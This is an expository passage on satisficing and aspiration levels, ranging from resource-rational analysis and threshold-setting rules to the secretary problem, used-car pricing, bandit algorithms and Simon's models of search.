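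The designer gains time, since the work can be done before any deadline and one design may serve for thousands of decisions. Russell and Subramanian also propose an easier target, a program that would match the best one if it ran on a machine faster by some fixed factor. One way to build it is to run a series of good programs in turn, designed for deadlines of one, two, four, eight and sixteen seconds, and so on. Suppose the real deadline is nine seconds. A machine four times as fast can do thirty-six seconds' worth of work by then, enough to finish the first five programs, which take thirty-one. The last of these was designed for sixteen seconds, so its result should be at least as good as that of the best nine-second program on the slower machine.

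This combined program has no way to determine when to stop if delay reduces a result's value at a steady rate and no deadline interrupts the program. Russell and Subramanian give it an aspiration level, and it stops at the first result that meets that level.

### Resource-rational analysis

People do not have a designer in this sense, but evolution and learning might do a similar job. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that psychologists look for the best heuristic that a human brain could carry out, meaning the one that maximises

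E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used]

The researcher starts with the problem a person has to solve, makes assumptions about which mental operations are available and what they cost, and derives the best heuristic. The researcher then compares the heuristic's predictions with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. The heuristic derived this way can be satisficing. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Caplin and colleagues that taking the first option above an adjustable aspiration level is optimal in certain problems where information is costly.

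More recent work describes the approach similarly. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), it reinterprets bounded rationality as optimality under constraints instead of a departure from optimality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as including the cost of cognitive resources in the agent's utility function.

Lieder and Griffiths argue that people never directly solve this problem, which is even harder than the original one and might seem to bring back the regress. They contrast their view with Stigler's, in which a shopper decides how long to go on comparing prices by weighing the expected saving against the cost. In their account, evolution, childhood development and experience have usually found a suitable heuristic already, and the person only has to use it.

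The heuristic is not necessarily the best one available. Rich and colleagues showed that finding good heuristics is intractable even for evolution. Lieder and Griffiths also accept that adaptation has limits, and they do not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. They expect the theory to work least well in new environments and in rare situations with little at stake. If many heuristics do almost equally well, there may also be little pressure towards the best one.

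### Costs inferred from behaviour

A theory that counts mental costs can become too flexible, because nobody can observe those costs directly. When offers are uniform between 0 and 1, any threshold t is optimal if each offer costs (1 − t)²/2. An economist who sees a seller accept the first offer above $16,000 can infer that each offer costs $4,050 and call the seller rational. If the advertising costs only $200, the economist can attribute the other $3,850 to stress. The economist could justify a threshold of $18,000 or $24,000 in the same way.

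Lieder and Griffiths call the freedom to revise assumptions about mental limits a "double-edged sword" because it can reveal real limits but can also make a poor model fit behaviour that is simply irrational. They recommend measuring the limits independently or, where that is impossible, judging a model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not built to explain. They concede that, at worst, their approach could supply "slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations" than the standard theory, which would put it close to Friedman's defence of maximisation.

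In a commentary published with the article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the theory does not restrict what counts as a limit. A researcher can use limited time to explain decisions, limited storage to explain memory, and limited effort to explain language. They warn that this may encourage "just-so" theorising and suggest always using the same limit, the amount of information a person can encode. The choice of limit affects what the theory predicts. Liu notes that the best behaviour may be a heuristic or a muted response to new evidence, depending on how a model represents mental costs.

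An economist can test an inferred search cost by changing the problem. Suppose the seller who accepts anything above $16,000 moves to a district where offers range from $15,000 to $35,000. If each offer costs $4,050 to obtain, the threshold should rise to about $22,300. A seller who still accepts $16,000 is not optimising with that cost, and an economist who then infers a higher cost to fit the behaviour is no longer testing the theory.

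*Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applies this kind of test to perception. In an earlier experiment, people saw circles of several colours and had to name the most common colour. They seemed to retain little about the other colours. This could have been a limit on what they could perceive, or an efficient strategy of ignoring information they did not need. The researchers therefore ran three experiments in which success depended increasingly on knowing about the whole range of possibilities. If people had been using a shortcut, they should abandon it once it no longer helped, whereas a fixed limit would remain. The researchers concluded that the demands of the task do shape how complex people's perceptions are.

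The theory can also fail such tests. Lieder and Griffiths report that Holmes and Cohen (2014) compared people's choices in simple perceptual tasks with the policy that would earn the most per second. People gathered more evidence than that policy required, although psychologists often say that people decide too hastily.

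## Setting the threshold from past results

To calculate the reservation value, a house seller must know the distribution of offers and the cost of obtaining them. Most people know only how earlier options turned out. They can still set a threshold from those results, and the simplest method requires only ranking them.

### Ranking past results

Suppose a manager has the test scores of 100 past applicants for similar jobs. New applicants come one at a time, and the manager will hire the first who beats a chosen score from this record. Assume the old and new scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties.

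The next applicant is then equally likely to have any rank among the 101 people, so the chance of beating all 100 earlier ones is 1/101. With n past results, the chance is 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution.

It might seem that a manager who insists on beating the record will wait for about 101 applicants. In fact the expected wait is infinite. The manager is still waiting after m new applicants if the best of all n + m people was among the first n, which has a probability of n/(n + m). The expected wait is the sum of these probabilities for every m from zero upwards:

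n/n + n/(n + 1) + n/(n + 2) + …

This sum grows without limit. Half of such searches end within 100 applicants, but one in ten lasts longer than 900 and one in a hundred lasts longer than 9,900. The best past applicant may have been extraordinary, and the manager cannot tell from the ranks.

Lowering the threshold to the second-best score is enough to make the expected wait finite. The manager is then still waiting after m applicants only if the best two of all n + m people were both among the first n. That has a probability of n(n − 1)/((n + m)(n + m − 1)), and these terms add up to exactly n. With the threshold at the k-th best score, the same method gives

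expected wait = n/(k − 1)

For a record of 100 scores, the results are:

| Score to beat | Chance that the next applicant beats it | Half of searches end within | Average wait | Share of applicants better than the one hired, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0% | 100 | Infinite | 0.5% |
| 2nd best | 2.0% | 42 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 5th best | 5.0% | 15 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 10th best | 9.9% | 7 | 11 | 5.0% |

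A manager who lowers the threshold from the second-best past score to the tenth-best waits about a ninth as long and hires someone whom 5% of applicants would outscore, instead of 1%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much an interview costs and how much better the top scorers are at the job, and the manager cannot learn either from the ranks.

These figures are wrong if the pool of applicants changes. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the threshold was set so that 10% of applicants exceeded it. If a rival employer opens nearby and the average score falls by one standard deviation, only 1.1% of applicants exceed the threshold, and the average wait rises from 10 applicants to 89. If the average score rises by one standard deviation, 39% exceed it, and the manager will hire one of the first few applicants when a slightly longer search would find someone much better.

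The manager can guard against such changes by using only recent scores, but searches then take longer on average. About 10% of applicants beat the second-best of the last 20 scores, and about the same share beat the tenth-best of 100. However, the average wait is 20 applicants with the first threshold and 11 with the second, because a threshold taken from only 20 scores is sometimes far too high.

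The record must also include the people the manager turned down. Suppose it contains only 100 past hires, all from the top 10% of applicants. The tenth-best of them is then in roughly the top 1% of applicants, and the manager would have to see an average of 111 applicants to find one who beats that score.

### Learning the threshold during the search

An agent with no past results can use the first part of the search to set a threshold. In the secretary problem, an employer has to fill one post from N applicants, who arrive in random order. The employer can rank each applicant against the earlier ones but can't return to anyone already rejected, and succeeds only by hiring the best applicant. The best strategy is to turn down the first 37% of applicants and then hire the first one who is better than all of them.

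To see why, suppose the employer turns down the first s applicants. If the best applicant is in position j, after these, the employer gets that far only if the best of the previous j − 1 applicants was among the first s. This has a probability of s/(j − 1). Averaging over all positions gives, when N is large,

probability of success = x × ln(1/x), where x = s/N

This is highest when x is 1/e, or about 0.37, and the probability of success is then also about 37%.

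So even the best strategy fails more often than it succeeds. It also takes a long time. *Bounding rationality to the world* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2003) points out that the employer sees 74% of the applicants on average. In 37% of searches, the best applicant is among those turned down at the start, and the employer reaches the end of the list without finding anyone better. A manager who insists on beating the best of 100 past scores has the same difficulty, but the manager's search has no fixed end.

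Most employers would still value the second-best applicant. In 1999, Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller examined goals less strict than hiring the best applicant and found that they require a much smaller sample. With 100 to 1,000 applicants, an employer who wants someone in the top 10% can use the first dozen to set the threshold and then hire the next applicant who exceeds it. This succeeds more than 80% of the time, close to the maximum for any rule of this kind.

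The employer may instead want the highest quality on average. Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the employer takes the last applicant if nobody beats the threshold. The average quality of the person hired is

1 − 1/(2(s + 1)) − s/(2N)

The first subtracted term is the loss from setting the threshold after seeing too few people, and the second is the loss from turning down good people in order to set it. The two losses balance when s is about √N − 1, which is nine for 100 applicants.

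| Applicants turned down at the start, out of 100 | Chance of hiring the very best | Average quality | Applicants seen on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 0.86 | 14 |
| 9 | 22% | 0.91 | 31 |
| 12 | 26% | 0.90 | 38 |
| 37 | 37% | 0.80 | 74 |

An employer who turns down three people gets a better result on average than one who turns down thirty-seven, and sees less than a fifth as many applicants.

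In a 1997 experiment that Todd and Gigerenzer describe, Darryl Seale and Amnon Rapoport had 25 people search through sequences of 80 values, which they saw only as ranks. For 21 of them, the best description was a rule of this type, passing over some number of options and then taking the next one that was the best so far. Even so, the rule matched only between 41% and 74% of their decisions. People in such experiments usually stop too early to have the best chance of finding the top option. According to Artinger and colleagues, Todd and Miller suggest that these people may have a more forgiving goal.

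These rules rely on options coming in random order. In a university town, the best flats may go in June and the worst may still be empty in September. Someone who looks at a dozen flats in June and then waits for a better one may never find one. Todd and Gigerenzer accept that the rules work badly in these conditions, where a searcher needs to be able to take an option worse than one already seen.

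### Updating the threshold after each result

An agent that makes similar choices again and again can revise its threshold each time. The usual rule is a weighted average:

new threshold = (1 − w) × old threshold + w × latest result

The weight w is between 0 and 1. The old threshold already reflects earlier results, so the agent has to remember only one number, whereas the manager had to keep 100 scores.

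Suppose a market trader regards $500 a week as satisfactory and looks for a better pitch after any week below the threshold. A new road then takes away customers, and weekly takings fall permanently to $300. If w, the weight on the latest week's takings, is 0.5, the threshold falls to $325 after three weeks, and the trader soon stops looking. If w is 0.1, the threshold is still $446, and the trader keeps looking for much longer. But a high weight also makes the trader overreact to chance. A single week at $100 would lower a $500 threshold to $300 if w were 0.5, but only to $460 if w were 0.1. According to Greve (2002), in *Sticky aspirations*, managers who concentrate on current performance change their thresholds faster than those who concentrate on the past.

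Averaging can also lead an agent to the reservation value, even if the agent never learns the distribution. Suppose someone sells houses for a living, offers are uniform between 0 and 1, and each costs 0.02 to obtain. A threshold of 0.5 yields 0.71 on average after costs. If the seller adopts 0.71 as the new threshold, the average result rises to 0.786. A threshold of 0.786 yields almost 0.8, and the process settles at 0.8, the reservation value, because it is the only threshold that equals the average result it produces. Single sales vary a great deal, so the seller must give each new result a low weight and make many sales to get close. The seller must also subtract search costs from each result. Accepted offers are never below the threshold, so averaging them without subtracting costs would keep pushing it up and make searches longer and longer.

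Repeating one act can teach an agent to be content with too little. The trader who stays at the old pitch will eventually regard $300 as satisfactory, even if traders elsewhere in the town are taking $500. Richard Cyert and James March dealt with this in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) by including the results of comparable firms. Luo and Shinkle (2024) describe their rule as a sum in which each part has its own weight:

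new threshold = a × old threshold + b × own latest result + c × latest result of comparable firms

Suppose the trader's threshold has fallen to $320, and the new threshold gives a weight of 0.5 to the old one, 0.3 to the trader's takings and 0.2 to competitors' takings. If the trader takes $300 and competitors take $500, the new threshold is $350, so the trader has more reason to keep looking. An agent with no competitors for comparison could instead set an ambitious threshold occasionally, which under certain conditions leads it to the best option in the long run.

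How high an agent should aim relative to others depends on how it compares itself with them. *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations* (Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues, 2025) models a firm with many managers, each of whom has an option with a payoff between 0 and 1. Managers keep options that meet their threshold and replace the others at random. After each period, each option's payoff changes to a new random value with probability q.

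If all the managers use the same fixed threshold, the best one is 1/(1 + √q), where q is the chance that an option's payoff changes. The threshold is 0.91 when that chance is 1% and 0.67 when it is 25%. It falls because a long search for an excellent option is less worthwhile if the option will soon stop being excellent. But if managers compare themselves with the average of all the managers, they should aim for exactly the average, however often payoffs change. If they compare ranks, they should aim to beat 9% of their colleagues when the chance of change is 1%, and 33% when it is 25%.

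All three thresholds pick out the same managers. When payoffs change more often, more managers have a poor option at any given time, so the same payoff ranks higher. The average is the most convenient standard because a manager can use it without knowing how quickly the environment changes. It works in this model because everyone chooses from the same options and can see everyone else's results. A village shop that compared itself with the average supermarket would never be satisfied, because it doesn't have the same options.

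### Several goals

A weighted average requires each result to be a single number, but an agent may have several goals that it can't measure on one scale. The German economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory for such agents, first with Heinz Sauermann in 1962 and again in 1998. The agent has a threshold for each goal and moves it up or down in steps. It raises the thresholds in order of urgency as long as some option still meets them all, and lowers one when no option does. When it can't raise any threshold further, it takes the option that meets them.

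Suppose a family can afford three flats:

| Flat | Rooms | Walk to the school |
|---|---|---|
| Elm Street | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Mill Lane | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Park Road | 4 | 35 minutes |

The family starts by asking for two rooms within a thirty-minute walk of the school. It needs space most urgently, so it raises the first requirement to three rooms, which Mill Lane meets. No flat within thirty minutes has four rooms, so the family next shortens the maximum walk to twenty-five minutes and then twenty. A shorter limit would rule out Mill Lane, so the family takes that flat. If a short walk had been more urgent than space, the family would have cut the limit to ten minutes first and chosen Elm Street.

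Like the job seeker with fixed thresholds, the family never has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. But it is less likely than the job seeker to miss an option that is better in every respect. Selten's agent would keep raising its thresholds until only the better option met them, if it knew about both options and they differed by at least one step. However, the choice depends on which goal the agent considers most urgent at each point. Selten allows the order of urgency to change during the search, which is realistic but makes the choice hard to predict.

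### Used-car dealers

The most detailed evidence on how sellers adjust a threshold comes from the German used-car market. A dealer who sets a price is looking for a buyer willing to pay at least that much, and each week without a sale is evidence that the price is too high. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) followed online advertisements for two BMW models over 15 months. They compared cars that were identical on 27 advertised attributes and tracked 628 dealers' prices for 16,356 cars from the first day on sale to the last.

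Grouping the dealers statistically revealed three main strategies. In the table, a starting price of 0 is the price of the cheapest matching car, and 1 is the price of the most expensive.

| Strategy | Share of dealers | Share of cars | Average starting price | Time before each cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts at fixed intervals | 51% | 64% | 0.47 | 24 days |
| Cuts at shrinking intervals | 27% | 31% | 0.51 | 47 days, then 40, then 37 |
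| No change | 19% | 3% | 0.38 | None |
| Other | 3% | 2% | | |

Among dealers who changed their prices, the average change was a cut of 3.4%. A dealer who starts at €25,000 and cuts the price by this much every 24 days asks €24,150 after the first cut and about €23,330 after the next. Half of all cars sold within 21 days, so many probably sold at the first price.

This way of pricing explains why one of the researchers, while shopping for a car, found a dealership selling two BMWs of the same age and mileage, one more than 10% cheaper than the other. If a dealer cuts each car's price according to how long it has been on sale, identical cars that arrived at different times will have different prices. For 14% of the cars in the study, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day.

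Artinger and Gigerenzer conclude that 97% of the car dealers set prices with an aspiration level. That figure includes the 19% who never changed a price. Only 78% lowered that level when a car failed to sell, but those dealers offered 95% of the cars.

Falling prices are also weak evidence of learning by themselves, since a dealer who knew demand exactly might still reduce the price of an ageing car. Differences between regions are more informative. Dealers with more potential buyers should need less time to find out that a price is too high, and they did cut prices sooner. Each additional competitor in the region shortened the wait before a price cut by about 3%, as did each additional 100 inhabitants per square kilometre. But together, all the variables the researchers considered explained less than 8% of the variation in waiting times.

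The researchers also interviewed 55 dealers, 88% of whom said that they reconsider a price after a fixed interval, which fits the online data. When deciding how much to change it, 70% consult online platforms or market surveys, while the rest decide on the amount when they set the first price. Most dealers therefore seem to respond to both their own failure to sell and information about competitors, as Cyert and March's firms do.

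Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that the dealers' strategies earned an average profit of 18%, against 7% for a strategy of choosing prices at random within a certain range. The random strategy comes from Hal Varian's economic model of the whole market, which correctly predicts that average prices and the spread of prices both increase with the number of matching cars on offer. The comparison suggests that a dealer would be unwise to follow the model's strategy. It doesn't show that cutting prices at intervals is the best a dealer can do, because the researchers didn't test it against pricing methods designed for individual sellers. The profit estimates also rely on advertised prices and industry figures for costs.

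### Targets in firms

Firms often write their thresholds down as targets, which makes them easier to study. Lant (1992), in *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, used a business game that companies use to train staff. Teams of MBA students and practising managers made and sold two types of consumer product in a simulated market with competitors, and set a sales target before each round of decisions. Lant compared these targets with the predictions of several models. In one, a team adjusts its old target according to the gap between that target and its actual sales. Moving the target by a fixed share of the gap is the same as taking a weighted average of the old target and actual sales. In another model, the target is the best forecast the team could make from all available information. The adjustment model fitted the targets much better.

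Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, found that old targets and past performance had the same influence in a working company as among teams in a game. Real firms might have behaved differently, because a team in a game has little to go on besides its own results.

Firms can change how much weight they give to each kind of information. Blettner and colleagues (2015, summarised by Artinger and colleagues) followed magazine publishers over several years. The publishers based their targets mainly on their own past performance and on whether they had met earlier targets. When they came close to bankruptcy, they began to pay attention to their competitors' performance. Cyert and March's rule would not capture this change if its weights were fixed. Waiting until bankruptcy is close to look at competitors also seems risky,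 since a publisher that had looked earlier might have noticed sooner that it was falling behind.

Some thresholds hardly change. Nathan Berg found in 2014 that developers of office towers and shopping centres invest if they expect at least a certain percentage return within two or three years. This rule is also a form of satisficing, but it doesn't explain where the percentage comes from.

The studies of targets give clearer evidence of what firms aim for than of when they stop searching. A company may set a modest target so that its managers can meet it, and keep looking for improvements afterwards. The weights in these rules are also adjustable, which raises the same problem as inferring mental effort from behaviour.

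Artinger and colleagues concede that few models of satisficing under uncertainty specify how thresholds form and change, naming Cyert and March's theory and the study of magazine publishers as exceptions. The first threshold is especially hard to explain, because every updating rule starts from an existing one. Even the study of car dealers does little to explain it. The number of competitors, population density and regional wealth had no significant effect on a dealer's starting prices. The average mileage of the dealer's cars had a significant effect, but all the variables together explained only about 4% of the variation.

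## Trial and error

An agent that has set a threshold still needs a rule for what to do when its results fall short. If it faces the same choice repeatedly, it can try something else, see what happens and go back to whatever worked. It can do this without knowing the possible outcomes or their probabilities. With only a few acts to choose from, an agent that learns this way can end up choosing the best one almost every time. But if there are a great many, it can try only a tiny share of them, so trial and error works only if good acts are common or each trial helps the agent decide what to try next.

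### Keeping score

Suppose a fishing crew goes out each day either to the bay, where it always catches five crates, or to the headland, where it always catches eight. The crew doesn't know this at the start. In the 1990s Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that an agent in this position gives each act a score:

score = sum of (payoff − H) over every past use of the act

Here H is the threshold. An untried act scores zero, and the agent always chooses the act with the highest score. The full theory also weights each past result by how similar the earlier problem was to the present one, but the crew has the same problem every day.

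If the threshold is four crates, the crew stays forever at the first place it tries. If it starts in the bay, each day there adds one to the bay's score, and the headland's score stays at zero because the crew never goes there.

If the threshold is ten crates, neither place is satisfactory, as the bay falls five crates short each day and the headland two. A first day in the bay takes its score to −5, so the crew tries the headland, whose score falls to −2, −4 and −6 over the next three days. The bay now has the higher score, so the crew returns for a day, which lowers the bay's score to −10. Two more days at the headland bring its score to −10 as well, and the pattern repeats. The crew spends two days a week in the bay and five at the headland, because it uses each place in inverse proportion to its shortfall.

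| Threshold | What the crew does in the long run | Average catch per day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stays wherever it went first | 5 or 8 |
| 6 | Stays at the headland | 8 |
| 8.1 | Goes to the headland 31 days in 32 | 7.9 |
| 10 | Goes to the headland 5 days in 7 | 7.1 |
| 100 | Goes to the headland 51% of the time | 6.5 |

Any threshold between five and eight leads the crew to the better place. A threshold slightly above eight loses the crew very little, but one slightly below five may lose them three crates a day for ever. For the house seller, by contrast, aiming too high was the worse mistake.

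The score is a sum rather than an average, which matters when catches vary from day to day. Suppose the crew's first trip to the headland brings in only two crates. If the crew always went where its average catch was higher, it might never return. With a sum and a threshold of six, the headland scores −4, and each ordinary day in the bay lowers the bay's score by one. The bay's score soon falls below −4, and the crew tries the headland again.

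Averages are still useful for judging how good an act is. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) gives the example of a person who eats out every day and has a visitor in town for one night. The person may recommend the restaurant with the best average to the visitor but eat somewhere else, because they ate at that restaurant the day before.

### A threshold that moves

The crew could avoid both kinds of mistake by changing its threshold as it learns. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider a "realistic" agent, which usually updates its threshold as the market trader does, but uses the best average payoff it has found so far instead of the latest result. The agent is also "ambitious" in certain periods, when it sets the threshold a fixed amount above the best average. These periods never stop coming, but their share of all periods shrinks towards zero. Whenever the threshold changes,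 the agent rescores all its past results against the new one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that, with probability 1, the share of periods in which this agent chooses the act with the highest expected payoff approaches 100%. The theorem covers any finite number of acts, provided that each act's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution with a finite mean and variance. The agent doesn't need to know these distributions and can start with any threshold.

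Suppose the crew starts with a threshold of four, goes to the bay first, and gives the old threshold a weight of 0.9 each day. The threshold rises towards five without passing it, so the crew stays in the bay. On day 100 the crew is ambitious and raises the threshold to six. The 99 trips to the bay now have a total score of −99, so the crew tries the headland, and the threshold starts to climb towards eight.

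If the crew sets an ambitious threshold of nine again on day 1,000, it returns to the bay for nine days before the threshold has fallen far enough for it to go back. If it does the same on day 10,000, it spends about thirty days in the bay. These visits get longer, but much more slowly than the gaps between them, so the crew spends a shrinking share of its time in the bay.

The crew needs both habits. If it had been realistic but never ambitious, it would still be in the bay. If it had never adjusted a very high threshold to its results, both places would seem almost equally bad, and it would divide its time about evenly between them. A realistic agent that starts with a high enough threshold will probably find the best act without any later bursts of ambition, but how high that is depends on payoffs the agent doesn't know. Gilboa and Schmeidler conclude that it is "more important not to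 lose hope than to have great expectations".

The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. It also applies only when the same problem comes up repeatedly. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept that expected utility theory is also most plausible in that case, because a long record lets an agent estimate the probabilities. They think their own agent has one advantage: it has no prior beliefs, so it can't be misled by false ones.

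### Doing well without finding the best act

People often follow a simpler rule than keeping a running score. Suppose a commuter has two routes to work, repeats yesterday's route if it was on time, and otherwise switches. The first route is on time 90% of the time and the second 60%. The commuter therefore switches after 10% of days on the first route and 40% of days on the second, and in the long run takes the first route on 80% of days. The commuter is on time on 84% of days, compared with 90% for someone who always takes the first route and 75% for someone who chooses at random. If the first route were never late, the commuter would stay on it after taking it once.

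This fits a more general finding in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic* (Bendor, Kumar and Siegel, 2009), which models satisficing with an explicit threshold. The paper concludes that satisficing leads to the best possible behaviour in the long run in one class of problems, and to sensible but not optimal behaviour in all others. The model also predicts how often an agent will choose each action in certain repeated choices, which makes it easier to test than the claim that people settle for what is good enough.

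Computer scientists call repeated choices like these bandit problems, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. An agent can do well at them with very little memory. Halpern (2020) examines a simple machine that sets an expectation and keeps playing an arm as long as the arm meets it. With enough internal states, the machine performs almost optimally, and it gets worse only gradually as the number of states falls.

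The usual measure of performance is regret, the total amount by which the agent's acts fall short of the best act in expected payoff. In a typical noisy problem, even the best algorithms have a regret that never stops growing, though it grows slowly, because they must keep checking that some other act isn't better. A satisficer can count only shortfalls below the threshold:

satisficing regret = sum over all periods of max(H − expected payoff of the act chosen, 0)

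Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, give a method that keeps this total below a fixed limit, however long the agent continues, if some act's expected payoff is above the threshold. The limit may be high if the best act is only just above the threshold. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, picks an act the algorithm suggests, and repeats that act until the evidence no longer indicates that it meets the threshold. If no act is good enough, the agent does about as well as the ordinary algorithm would have.

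The agent loses this guarantee if payoffs can change without warning. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that even one change at an unknown time generally forces the total to grow with the logarithm of the number of periods. A long record of good results outweighs one bad run when payoffs are stable, but if acts can deteriorate, a bad run may mean that the act has become worse, and the agent, like the market trader, can react too quickly or too slowly. The logarithm grows slowly, so a few changes do only modest damage. This extra growth does not occur if one act is always satisfactory and no satisfactory act ever stops being so.

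Limited supplies create another difficulty. Suppose the crew needs an average of at least six crates a day, but has only enough fuel to reach the headland every other day. The bay alone yields too little, and going to the headland every day would use up the fuel halfway through the season. Alternating between them yields an average of 6.5 crates a day. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) handles this difficulty with an agent that looks for a satisfactory mixture of acts and sets aside part of each resource in case it uses more than expected. With this reserve, the agent can again keep its satisficing regret below a fixed limit if a satisfactory mixture exists.

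How sure a satisficer wants to be determines whether it ever stops experimenting. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, find that agents explore their options forever under some satisficing goals but only a finite number of times under others. An agent that wants to be only 95% sure that an option meets its threshold can stop once it has enough evidence to be that sure.

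### The score as an estimate

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing, which ranks acts exactly as the running score does when the threshold H is fixed. The rule multiplies each act's share of past trials by its average payoff minus H. Multiplying the result by the total number of trials gives the act's running score, the sum of (payoff − H).

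Adding the threshold to the value of an act doesn't change the ranking either, and it produces something that looks like an estimate of the act's payoff:

estimate = share of trials × average payoff + (1 − share of trials) × H

The less often the agent has tried an act, the closer this estimate is to the threshold. In one simulation, Shinriki and colleagues used two acts that succeed 20% and 80% of the time, with a threshold of 60%. The agent alternated between them for 100 trials and then chose for itself. By the formula, its estimate for the worse act should be about 40% at that point, and about 58% after another 900 trials in which it uses only the better act. The agent still has all its data, but it behaves as though it has forgotten some of its bad experience, so it is more willing to return to an old act if its current one starts to fail.

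Under this rule, the agent's ordinary regret stays below a finite limit if the threshold lies between the expected payoffs of the best and second-best acts. Shinriki and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with eight acts with random success rates. When they set the threshold midway between the best two acts, the rule had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, a rival satisficing algorithm. When they set it at 100%, which no act could reach, regret grew at a constant rate. A version of the rule that lowered the threshold in response to its results avoided this and again did better than SAT-UCB+.

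The first of these comparisons makes the rule look better than it is, because an agent that knew the midpoint between the best two acts would already know most of what it needed to learn. The gap between those two acts also shrinks as acts are added. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the best act beats the second-best by an average of 11 percentage points when there are eight acts, but by only 0.1 when there are a thousand. An agent with many acts therefore can't expect to pick a fixed threshold that only the best one meets, though it can still end up with a satisfactory act if it sets a lower threshold.

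### Too many acts to try

Gilboa and Schmeidler's ambitious agent finds the best act because it eventually tries every act many times. If it had 10^24 acts and tried one per second, trying each once would take more than two million times the age of the universe. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that with infinitely many acts and a high threshold, their agent would just keep trying new ones.

Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, show how much a satisficer can gain in this situation. They suppose that each act has a fixed payoff, which the agent learns by trying it once, and that payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After t trials of n acts, the chance that the agent has tried the best one is at most t/n, so a million trials of 10^24 acts would give it at most one chance in 10^18. But an agent that accepts any payoff within ε of the maximum needs only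 about 1/ε trials on average, as in random search.

Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm, does very badly here. An agent using it chooses each act with a probability equal to the chance that the act is the best. While most acts are untried, one of them is almost certainly better than anything the agent has found, so the agent keeps trying new acts and hardly ever repeats a good one. Its average payoff stays at about 0.5.

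The best value of ε depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Suppose a payoff in the next period is worth α times as much as the same payoff now. A satisficer rejects fewer than 1/ε acts on average, and loses about half a unit on each compared with the maximum. It then settles on an act that falls short by ε/2 on average, and that loss recurs in every later period. Together,

total loss ≤ 1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1 − α))

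The right side is smallest when ε = √(1 − α), where it equals 1/√(1 − α), the same limit that Russo and Van Roy prove. If α is 0.99, the agent should accept any payoff above 0.9, and will lose at most 10 in total. An agent that never repeated an act would lose 50. If α is 0.9999, the figures are 100 and 5,000, so the advantage of satisficing increases with the agent's patience.

Russo and Van Roy attribute the difference to how much the agent has to learn. It needs about 80 bits of information to identify the best of 10^24 acts, but about 4.7 bits to identify the first act within 0.1 of the maximum, and adding more acts doesn't increase the second figure.

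As with the forty-switch lock, none of this helps much if good acts are extremely rare, unless the agent can learn something about acts it hasn't tried. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a website with an enormous number of advertisements, which differ in features such as bright colours or a picture of a celebrity. Showing one advertisement gives evidence about every other advertisement with the same features. The website can learn which features attract customers, then search the advertisements that have them for one that does well enough.

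### Simon's safe

Plans usually have this kind of structure because they combine smaller decisions. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100^10 combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly needs about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one by one. Each dial takes about 50 attempts on average, so all ten take about 500.

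The click helps so much because the burglar learns from it that one dial is set correctly, whatever the settings of the other nine. Simon thought that people solve most problems by trial and error guided by signs of progress. A mathematician looking for a proof transforms one expression into another, checks whether the new one is closer to the goal, and abandons lines that make no progress. Simon attributed all such guidance to feedback, either from the present attempt or from earlier experience with similar problems.

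Signs of progress are useful only if the agent can keep what it has achieved. Simon illustrates this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When Tempus stops to answer the telephone, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts and then joins them, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. A more exact calculation gives about 2,000 times.

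### Local search

In most real problems, an agent can't check whether each separate decision is right, but it can often tell whether a whole plan has improved. In local search, the agent starts with some option, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the result is better, and repeats until no small change improves it.

The agent may then have reached a local optimum, an option better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Suppose a café is deciding whether to serve lunches and whether to hire a cook.

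| | No cook | Cook |
|---|---|---|
| No lunches | $100 a day | $60 a day |
| Lunches | $70 a day | $150 a day |

A café makes a profit of $100 a day. Either of two changes would reduce that profit if made alone, but both together would raise it to $150. An owner who makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never discover this.

In the late 1980s, the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed the NK model, which shows how such traps multiply. An option consists of N yes-or-no decisions. Each decision's contribution depends on that decision and K others, and the value of the option is the average of all the contributions. Each contribution is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for every combination of those K + 1 decisions.

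If K is zero, each decision can be judged separately, as with the clicking safe. The only local optimum is the best option, so local search always finds it. As K increases, changing one decision affects the contributions of more of the others, and the number of local optima grows.

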